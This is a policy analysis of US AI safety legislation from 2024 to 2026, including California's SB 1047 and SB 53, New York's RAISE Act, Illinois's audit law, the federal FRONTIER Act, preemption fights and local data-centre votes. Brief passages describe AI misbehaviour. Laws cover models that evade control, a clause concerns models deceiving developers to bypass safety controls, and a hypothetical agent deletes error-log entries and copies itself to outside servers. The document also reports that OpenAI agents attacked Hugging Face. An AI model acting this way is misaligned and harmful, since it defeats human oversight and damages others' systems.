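State legislators passed four bills on catastrophic risk from AI between 2024 and 2026, and three became law. Bereaved parents campaigned for the chatbot bills, but no AI system had yet caused a catastrophe, so these bills had no victims' families to campaign for them. Their sponsors relied instead on warnings from researchers and the AI companies themselves.

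### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. Its co-sponsors, the outside groups that help write and promote a bill in the state, included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which works on catastrophic risk. So specialists were involved in drafting it long before most voters could have heard of it.

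The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Engineers often estimate the number of operations as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable values inside a model and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with one trillion parameters would cross the line after about 17 trillion tokens. This measures the size of the training run, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous the resulting model is.

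Few American bills have addressed loss of control as directly as this one. It would have required developers to test whether a model could cause a "critical harm" and to hold it back if the risk was unreasonable. Critical harms included a biological weapon that caused mass casualties, and at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed with little human supervision. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits. Developers would have had to be able to turn off models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

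Wiener gave up several provisions that August after companies objected. False statements to the state about safety would no longer count as perjury, and the attorney general could no longer sue over careless practices before harm had happened or become imminent. The final version also dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside an existing agency instead. Some of the changes followed suggestions from Anthropic, which then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

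Parts of the industry, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, still opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democratic members of Congress from California. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, supported it. But Fei-Fei Li, an equally prominent computer scientist at Stanford, argued that it would harm academic research and open-source software.

Polls from the two sides gave opposite results. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found in late August that 70 percent of Californians supported the bill and 13 percent opposed it. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28 percent in favour and 46 percent against.

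The two polls described the bill very differently. The institute's question mentioned safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm. The chamber's described a new agency and orders from state bureaucrats, and said small startups might be fined tens of millions of dollars. Yet the bill applied only to developers that spent more than $100 million training a model, or more than $10 million adapting one. The institute's result is the better guide to opinion because its description was closer to the bill and its result is similar to those of other polls on safety testing. But few respondents probably knew much about SB 1047 beforehand, so the governor could have believed that most Californians liked the idea and still expected to lose very few votes by rejecting it.

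Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) notes that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Newsom mainly objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models regardless of their use, and ignored smaller models in sensitive settings. He feared that this would give the public a "false sense of security."

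Newsom was right that a model's size is an imperfect test of its danger. His argument about use is weaker, because the risk that a model helps someone make a pathogen depends on what the model can do, not on whether a hospital or power station has installed it. He did accept that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also wasn't opposed to regulating AI in general, since he signed more than a dozen other AI bills that September, including several on deepfakes.

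The bill's supporters appealed to distrust of the industry. Sen. Scott Wiener said in a statement from his office that companies' voluntary commitments are "not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public." Economic Security California Action, another co-sponsor, said in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that the public wanted accountability from large technology companies. CalChamber (2024) thanked the governor for stopping a bill that would have "stifled AI innovation." Distrust may have helped the bill through the legislature, but it was not enough to overcome the governor's objections. Legislators did not override the veto, and they have not overridden any veto in more than four decades.

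### The expert report and SB 53

Newsom responded to criticism of his veto by asking experts for advice. Li led the group with Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In their final report in June 2025, they recommended that developers disclose their safety practices, that outsiders check those practices, and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect reports of incidents. They drew lessons from tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which had known more about the harm their products did than they told the public.

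That is close to the argument for distrust based on companies' incentives, but the experts reached it through the history of other industries and did not rely on polls showing public suspicion.

Wiener had introduced SB 53 early in 2025 as a narrow bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. After the report, he added requirements that developers publish a safety framework, report critical incidents and, from 2030, undergo outside audits. The legislature removed the audits in September. The bill also lacked two central parts of SB 1047, the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Anthropic endorsed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups remained opposed. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

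The governor and the bill's sponsor were the same as in 2024. The biggest change was in the text, which now required less of companies and had the support of the governor's own advisers. Models had also become more capable, and the US Senate had just rejected a ban on state AI laws. Any of these changes could have helped the bill become law. A sudden change in public opinion is one of the less likely explanations, as there is no sign that Californians had become much more distrustful since 2024.

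The removal of the audit requirement is what people who emphasise organised interests would expect. Audits are popular and the expert group had recommended some form of outside check, but legislators dropped the requirement late in the session, with little public attention. The timing doesn't prove that lobbying was responsible, since legislators may also have doubted that there would be enough qualified auditors.

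### How New York's bill came to resemble California's

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 was finished. Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill, which was closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was. It barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

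Governor Kathy Hochul waited until December to sign the act, after its sponsors had agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and narrowed what counts as an incident. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The amendments broadened the act in one respect, by lowering the threshold for the harm it covers from at least 100 people to more than 50.

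Ten months later Hochul signed New York's strict law on chatbots for children. New Yorkers distrusted AI companies both times, but the chatbot law had known victims and an election six days away, while the RAISE Act had neither. This supports the view that visible harm protects a bill's requirements better than general distrust does. It is only one comparison, though, and the companies may have fought harder over the RAISE Act because it could have delayed their most valuable models.

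### Outside audits in Illinois, whistleblowers in Connecticut

Illinois passed a law that goes further than California's and New York's, with almost no opposition. The House approved SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 on May 27, 2026 (Tech Jack Solutions, 2026). Only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, according to the Daily Herald. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6.

Illinois's law is modelled substantially on California's and New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls a significant step beyond the other two states. The law also protects whistleblowers more strongly than California's does, while New York's has no such protection. Large developers must let employees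 report concerns anonymously, update them monthly on their reports, and give directors a quarterly summary, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

CCIA, a trade association of technology firms, objected that no credible auditing industry yet existed. The law partly addresses this objection by delaying the audits until 2028, though it takes effect in January 2027. It also sets rules for how auditors must avoid conflicts of interest and publish their findings.

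OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, which is evidence against the idea that legislators needed public anger to overcome a united industry. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier. It may have changed its position partly because SB 315 does not stop a company from releasing a model. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) says that the bill's auditors check whether a company has followed its own safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework could still pass.

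OpenAI also published a blueprint on June 2, 2026, proposing a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). A company with that plan has good reason to support a state bill it finds acceptable. OpenAI may also have worried about its reputation with a distrustful public, but public distrust would then have had much less influence than if it had forced the company to accept a rule it opposed.

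Pritzker also had far fewer leading AI companies to lose than a governor of California, who has to consider whether they will move away. That would help explain why audits survived in Illinois after California had dropped them, even if public opinion was the same in both states.

Connecticut's law is much narrower. State Senator James Maroney's broad bills of 2024 and 2025 passed the Senate, then died in the House as Governor Ned Lamont resisted them. They mainly concerned discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. The 2026 law covers several other subjects, but on frontier models it only protects employees who report wrongdoing. That protection can still be useful, because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows about a dangerous test result. However, the law doesn't require companies to assess risks, so there may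 be no such results for employees to report.

### What the texts require

The table compares the vetoed bill, the three state frontier laws and the leading federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026. Connecticut's law imposes none of these duties.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
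| Harm threshold | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | As in California | Mass casualties or major property damage | 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Testing | Tests before release, and no release if risk is unreasonable | Published framework and risk assessments | As in California | Published framework for managing risk | Published framework and risk assessments |
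| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, sooner if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly, with continuing review of the largest developers |
| Liability | Attorney general can sue, mostly after harm | Attorney general can sue | Attorney general can sue | Attorney general can sue | Federal and participating state attorneys general can sue |
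| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order |
| Loss of control | Covers crimes by poorly supervised models, and requires a way to shut them down | Covers models that evade control | As in California | Covers models that escape control | Covers models that evade control |

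Penalties fell sharply after the veto. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, SB 1047 allowed a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation, ten times the $1 million maximum under SB 53. SB 53 applies most of its duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so its maximum fine is at most 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act, a violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million.

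All of these texts address loss of control, although few voters bring it up unprompted and federal documents rarely cover misalignment in detail. Their wording is also fairly technical. California, for example, requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. That clause almost certainly came from people who follow alignment research, since legislators responding only to general unease about AI would be unlikely to write it.

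In California, a loss of control is a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. If the agent described earlier deleted entries from an error log and copied itself to outside servers without hurting anyone, the company would have to report it only if the deception clause applied. That would depend on whether a few deleted log entries showed a higher risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act's summary counts any loss of control as an incident. But under either text a company can report only what it notices, and neither requires a particular method for detecting a model that hides its behaviour.

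### The FRONTIER Act

In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan published a first draft of a federal law, the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) lists the draft's main requirements for frontier developers as transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection and outside verification. The draft would also have limited state AI laws for three years. Roll Call (2026) reports that this limit drew immediate objections, even though Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized."

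Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced a revised bill, now called the FRONTIER Act. It displaced fewer state laws, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists no whistleblower protection. But the bill had stronger outside checks than any of the state laws.

It sorts developers into tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on the model. A developer counts as "large" if it has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and it must then also maintain a safety framework and undergo yearly audits. These thresholds cover companies that the state laws would not. For example, a laboratory with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending is below California's revenue threshold but could still train a very capable model.

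The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The organisation would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, as well as whether the company had kept its promises. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding.

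The standard for adequate precautions is debatable. They must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits but has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

so a verifier who compared only the totals would approve the model. But the company and its customers would receive most of the benefits, while people who had never agreed to the risk could suffer the losses. By leaving out who bears the risk, the bill follows what Slovic described as the specialists' way of thinking more than the public's.

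The bill's supporters wanted to show that they had not acted out of fear. One endorser, quoted in Capitol Releases, said it "wasn't a panic bill scribbled over a weekend." Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, praised it as light-touch. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters credited advice from researchers, experts and civil society groups and welcomed a uniform standard in place of a "fifty-state patchwork." These supporters had an interest in making the bill sound moderate and well-informed, but they described a familiar process of drafting and consultation among specialists.

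Incidents involving AI models then gave the sponsors something more concrete to cite. OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill because of the attacks. In September, Trahan and nine other members from both parties urged House leaders to "respond swiftly and effectively to these warning shots before true catastrophes occur." The passages of their letter quoted in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) mention these incidents and economic and national security, but not public opinion.

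House leaders had not acted by mid-September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) noted that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act was still awaiting action in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). So the first serious incidents got the attention of lawmakers who already worked on AI, but did not have the effect on Congress that Love Canal had.

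Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, combined with limits on state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own principles in October. *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a plan for the federal government to help test models. Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow, Targeted News Service reported. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce the bill.

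### The June 2026 executive order

The Trump administration restricted frontier models before Congress had passed any law about them. The process began in April, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had exceptional hacking abilities. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on May 21 but rejected the draft hours beforehand. He reportedly did so after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group.

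Trump signed a weaker version of the order on June 2. Under it, developers can voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that a clause in the order rules out reading it as authorising mandatory licensing, but that the order still sets up government tests that a mandatory system would need.

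Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and another model, Fable, from public access. On June 26 OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad release in early July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

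Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps amount to licensing, because companies now know what may happen if they refuse a "voluntary" request. He also calls them licensing in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The article points out that the administration has not published its framework, so outsiders don't know which models it covers. Protect Democracy, a watchdog group, is suing to obtain information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

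Conner is a critic of the administration, but people on the right have reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime." The description fits GPT-5.6 well, since OpenAI waited for the government's agreement before releasing it widely. The action against Anthropic was more like a product recall. Two episodes in one summer are not much evidence of a settled system, and the arrangement lacks features a licensing law would normally have, such as published criteria and a way to appeal.

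Most Americans want roughly this kind of control, according to polling that Public Citizen cites, but nothing in the history of the order suggests that their opinion influenced it. Officials acted because of evidence about what a model could do, one adviser reportedly persuaded the president to delay, and the administration kept the rules secret from the public. Any match between the policy and public opinion therefore looks like coincidental representation, whose value Enns and Gilens disagree about.

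Distrust of government may have had more effect on Congress's response. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only by emergency order. A developer could demand a hearing, at which the commerce secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Conner likewise wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict dangerous models temporarily, subject to disclosure and judicial review. The sponsors had included outside verification in their June draft, before the export controls, but these limits on the government would address the problem that the summer's events had exposed.

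### How much distrust mattered

Safety groups, academics and legislative sponsors did most of the drafting, and each state borrowed from the one before. Companies and governors then helped decide which duties remained. Public opinion can't explain details such as why developers must report a model that deceives them, or why the threshold for a training run is 10²⁶ operations.

Public distrust also did little to protect the strictest provisions. California dropped audits, New York dropped its ban on risky releases, and both set lower penalties than earlier bills had, while large majorities said they wanted safety tests. Illinois restored the audits, but with the support of two leading developers. If distrust had been a strong protection, we would expect at least one clear case where legislators kept a demanding rule despite united opposition from leading developers.

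Distrust probably made it easier to vote for these bills. Wiener's argument that voluntary promises are unreliable would have been much less persuasive if people had trusted AI companies, and a legislator could support SB 315 without fear that constituents would object. Distrust may also have encouraged companies to accept moderate laws before stricter ones arrived. But the lopsided votes are weak evidence of its influence, because legislators also had expert advice, bill language that other states had tried, and the support of some developers.

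Safety groups and expert advisers seem to have mattered most in the states, while evidence from the models themselves became more important in Washington during 2026. Specialists still had to explain why a hacking incident with no known deaths was a warning of something worse. This route to legislation is very different from an availability cascade, and it is slower and easier to block, as the veto of SB 1047 and the delays in Congress show.

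Public opinion may have had more influence than the record shows. Legislators rarely cite polls to explain their votes, and Hochul or OpenAI might have demanded larger concessions if the public had been indifferent. The revised FRONTIER Act will be a better test of that influence, because AI has become a bigger election issue since the states passed their first laws. If members of Congress keep the emergency powers and daily fines despite objections from major developers, and cite their constituents in doing so, distrust will have protected a frontier law in a way that it did not in California or New York.

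## Public distrust in the fights over federal preemption and data centres

Distrust of AI companies did little to protect the strictest parts of the frontier-model laws, but it seems to matter more when people want to stop something. Blocking a proposal takes less agreement than passing one, because people who oppose it for different reasons don't have to settle on an alternative. Two cases from 2025 and 2026 show this best: Republican leaders' attempts to override state AI laws, and local opposition to data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models.

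### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's main tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One section would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Its supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down and help China. Some members hadn't noticed the section, including Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, who said afterwards that she would have voted against the bill if she had known about it.

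The Senate took up the bill under budget rules that let a simple majority pass it but exclude most provisions that don't affect spending or revenue. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. By then 40 state attorneys general from both parties had objected to the ban, and 17 Republican governors soon did too.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, was decisive in defeating the ban. Her state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She negotiated a five-year version of the ban with Cruz that exempted some laws on child safety and artists' likenesses, then abandoned it about a day later, arguing that it could still let large technology companies exploit children, creators and conservatives. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the ban, with only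 Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

Senators disliked the ban less than that margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove it because, after Blackburn withdrew, a vote to keep it would have achieved nothing and given an opponent material for an attack ad.

Advocacy groups circulated surveys in which most voters opposed the ban, but these don't seem to have decided the outcome. The Republicans who turned against the ban talked mainly about children, artists and states' rights. Blackburn's argument relied on distrust of technology companies and would have persuaded fewer people if the public had trusted them. But governors and attorneys general would probably have objected anyway, because they had their own powers to defend. The industry was also divided, since Anthropic's chief executive publicly opposed the ban.

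Republican leaders tried again that autumn, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). They considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, but the final text left it out.

The House vote became a liability a year later. *Voters deliver "AI earthquake," rebuking tech and billionaires* (Curi, 2026) reports that Democratic groups ran advertisements attacking House Republicans for the vote, and that Democrats beat incumbents in Ohio, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania. Those members had voted for an enormous budget bill that contained other unpopular provisions, so their defeats are weak evidence about preemption alone. But the advertisements gave other members of Congress a reason to be wary of voting for preemption.

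### The December 2025 executive order

After Congress had twice failed to pass preemption, Trump signed the executive order on state AI laws described earlier. In it, he directed the new task force to challenge laws that were not "minimally burdensome", and his advisers to draft a federal law that would override them. The draft was supposed to leave some subjects to the states, including child safety and data centre infrastructure. These exemptions applied to the proposed legislation and did not formally prevent the task force from suing over a child safety law, but they suggested that such a lawsuit was unlikely.

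Counts by Brennen only partly support the idea that the order steered states towards the subjects it spared.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI laws by July 1 | 121 | 109 |
| States with at least one by July 1 | 39 | 29 |
| Data centre laws by July 1 | 27 | 28 |
| Companion chatbot laws | 2 in the whole year | 14 by July 1 |

Chatbot laws multiplied, but they followed widely reported deaths and two state laws that legislators could copy. The number of data centre laws hardly changed, but many in 2026 imposed restrictions, after 15 years in which most had offered tax breaks. Consumer protection also expanded, although Brennen doesn't list it among the subjects the order spared. He acknowledges that chatbots and data centres would have attracted attention without the order.

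The threat to withhold broadband money seems to have had little effect on which states passed AI laws. States that had passed AI laws by July had an average of $742 million at stake, compared with $921 million for those that had not. But California accounts for about half of that gap, and it passed AI laws in September. Party control made little difference either. Sixty-nine percent of states under full Democratic control had passed AI laws, as had 61 percent of those under full Republican control.

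Ten fewer states passed AI laws than the year before, which may have been the order's main effect, though a single year's drop could have other causes. The order did not stop the states most determined to act. In June, Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026) described states as increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning, and Illinois passed the kind of frontier-model law the administration opposed. Advocacy groups also resisted, and the privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move towards preemption since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

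### How Colorado cut back its law

Colorado's 2024 AI act was the broadest state law on algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when software treats people worse because of characteristics such as race or disability. It covered AI systems that help make important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and loans. Companies that built or used these systems would have had to assess the systems' risks, disclose how they used them and guard against discrimination.

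CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026), a history of Colorado's AI bills, describes how legislators narrowed the state's AI act under industry pressure before passing it. In August 2025 they delayed its start from February to June 2026. That October Governor Jared Polis convened a group to rethink the act, with members from consumer groups, hospitals, schools, small businesses, large technology companies and venture capital firms. In December Trump criticised the act by name in his order. In March 2026 the governor's group unanimously proposed replacing it.

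The proposal moved the burden from companies to the people their software is used to assess. Under the 2024 act, a landlord who used software to score applicants for a flat would have had to look for discrimination in advance, as would the software's developer. Under the proposal, the landlord would have to tell applicants about the software and, after a refusal, explain the decision within 30 days. A rejected applicant could correct wrong data and ask for a person to review the case. Only the attorney general could enforce these duties, and companies would have 90 days to fix a violation before facing penalties.

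These rights help someone whose file contains a mistake, but they are much less useful against discrimination. Suppose the software approves 60 percent of applicants without disabilities and 40 percent of equally reliable applicants with disabilities. Each applicant sees only their own decision and its explanation, which may look reasonable. Somebody has to compare many decisions to see the pattern, and the 2024 act would have made companies responsible for doing that.

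Legislators replaced the original act along these lines in May, despite public concern about biased decisions. This is good evidence that organised interests decide what laws contain. But consumer groups had joined the unanimous recommendation, so industry did not simply defeat the public. Those groups may have thought the new version was better, or feared that they would otherwise end up with less.

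Other Colorado bills followed a similar pattern. The state passed three laws on deepfakes in two years, but a bill to stop landlords from coordinating rents through software failed in 2024, and the governor vetoed another in 2025. CAID concludes that successful bills tended to address specific harms to identifiable victims without provoking intense industry opposition. Public support wasn't enough even when nobody powerful objected. Legislators would not fund three popular proposals to use AI against wildfires.

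### What people object to in data centres

Data centres quickly became unpopular. A September 2025 poll by the news site Heatmap, cited in Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026), found the public evenly split, with 44 percent in support. PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reported that opposition in Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys rose from 49 percent early in 2026 to 61 percent that summer. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* found that 63 percent opposed having a data centre in or near their community, up 21 points from Emerson's previous poll on the question.

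Most objections to data centres concern their local effects. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists water and electricity demand, land use, and noise from cooling systems and generators. Residents also fear higher bills and lower property values. Supporters point to construction jobs and tax revenue, but a finished data centre employs few people for its size, so its neighbours may bear most of the burden while its customers live elsewhere. Their situation closely resembles that of the factory's neighbours, who never agreed to the risk, and Slovic's defence of lay judgment applies well to it.

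Distrust of the data centres' owners adds to these complaints. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) describes focus groups run by Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal. Participants called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether the buildings would be used for surveillance. Telling participants that data centres make GPS and Netflix possible did little to persuade them, because those services already worked.

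Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, linked this hostility to years of distrust of social media companies and to AI executives' own warnings about job losses. He also cautioned against dismissing worries about bills and water as irrational. Both points can be true, but they imply different remedies. A company could address complaints about bills by paying for its own power supply, but people who distrust the company may not believe its promise to do so.

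### State laws and local votes

Many of the 28 data centre laws that states passed by July 2026 deal with electricity costs. Oklahoma, for example, requires utilities to charge large users for the costs of serving them, including costs that other customers would otherwise bear if a data centre closed early. Alabama ordered its utility regulator to review large power contracts, and Idaho limited where data centres can buy cooling water. Washington and Maine removed some tax breaks. Most of these measures are public utility laws, and none concerns how an AI model behaves.

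Stopping construction altogether was harder at the state level. Lawmakers in Maine and New York passed temporary bans, but Maine's governor vetoed its ban, and New York's was still awaiting a decision in July. By then, dozens of cities had imposed their own pauses.

Voters were much less hesitant when they could decide directly. On November 3, 2026, opponents of development won 40 of the 41 local contests that the election site Ballotpedia tracked. Voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped developers. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) used a broader count and found that opponents won 46 of 47 contests across ten states. Opponents took 73 percent of roughly 260,000 votes.

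In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council rezoned about 546 acres for data centres, and residents collected enough signatures to force a vote. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80 percent of voters still chose to overturn the rezoning. Nine other Ohio towns passed bans, some on every data centre and some only on those using more than 25 megawatts.

The only exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75 percent of 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. The ballot's wording may explain the result. Lundry found that restrictions averaged 76 percent support when the ballot mentioned data centres and 64 percent when it didn't. Harwood's rule covered industry in general, so it could also have burdened businesses that voters liked.

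These results overstate national opposition, because a contest usually reaches the ballot only where a project has already angered people. But Persily saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted on the restrictions. Opposition was also broad outside the towns that voted. A Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centre construction.

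The governors' races could affect computing capacity more than all the local votes combined. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa campaigned for a moratorium lasting until the legislature passed rules on water, electricity, air and property rights, in a session that ends in mid-2027. Curi cites an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that Texas accounts for 41 percent of the new US capacity expected in 2028. With Ohio, Georgia and Arizona included, nearly two-thirds of that capacity could face delays.

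That figure is the amount that could be delayed, and the amount actually delayed will probably be much smaller. Most data centres due in 2027 are already under construction, and most analysts don't expect Democrats to block new ones permanently. A long pause would slow AI development even if nobody meant it as a safety measure. But it wouldn't require companies to test their models, and companies could build in another state or country.

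### Campaign money on both sides

Leading the Future, the industry-backed political network that opposed Alex Bores, announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in August 2025. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that committees favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories.

In South Carolina, money from AI interests may have hurt the candidate it was meant to help. The Republican senator Darline Graham received $4.5 million of it, more than almost any other candidate. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, won after running advertisements that called Graham "Data Center Darline".

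Candidates and their allies also spent heavily on the same subject. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that Climate Power, an environmental advocacy group, counted $311 million in advertisements that mentioned AI data centres, using figures from the advertising tracker AdImpact. Democrats accounted for $234 million and Republicans for $71 million. The total includes the full cost of advertisements that may have mentioned data centres only in passing, so it can't be compared directly with the industry's donations of more than $180 million.

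It is hard to tell whether candidates lost votes by supporting the industry. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress on AI policy and classed 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost as "boosters". That count has to be compared with the share of boosters among Republicans in competitive seats. If 80 percent of those Republicans were boosters, we would expect 12 of the 15 losers to be boosters even if their position had no effect on the vote.

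The evidence on advertising points the other way and has a similar problem. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, which left Democrats little to attack. Another explanation is that candidates in difficult races advertise more, so the comparison partly measures how difficult the races were.

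### Whether AI decided votes

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, and people immediately disagreed about how much AI had to do with it. Buchanan said that when Cygnal asked people what had driven their votes, AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent". CBS News (2026) reported that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters in its exit polls. Climate Power cited a Hart Research survey in which battleground voters preferred Democrats on data centres by 21 points, though neither party had led on the issue in August.

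These results are compatible because the pollsters asked different questions.

| Survey | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, reported by Mills | What drove people's votes | AI 1%, last among the options |
| NBC News in October, reported by Reason | Most important issue facing the country | AI data centres 3% |
| Exit polls, reported by CBS News | How much of a factor data centres were | A major factor for more than half |
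| Hart Research, reported by NJTODAY.NEWS | Which party voters preferred on data centres | Democrats ahead by 21 points |

When voters must choose one issue, many choose the economy, which leaves a smaller share for everything else. About four in ten voters named it the most important issue in PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), and another three in ten named the state of democracy. Voters who rate an issue by itself can call it a major factor without ranking it above any other. Someone who voted mainly over the cost of living could truthfully count towards both Cygnal's 1 percent and the exit polls' majority, especially if they blamed data centres for their electricity bill.

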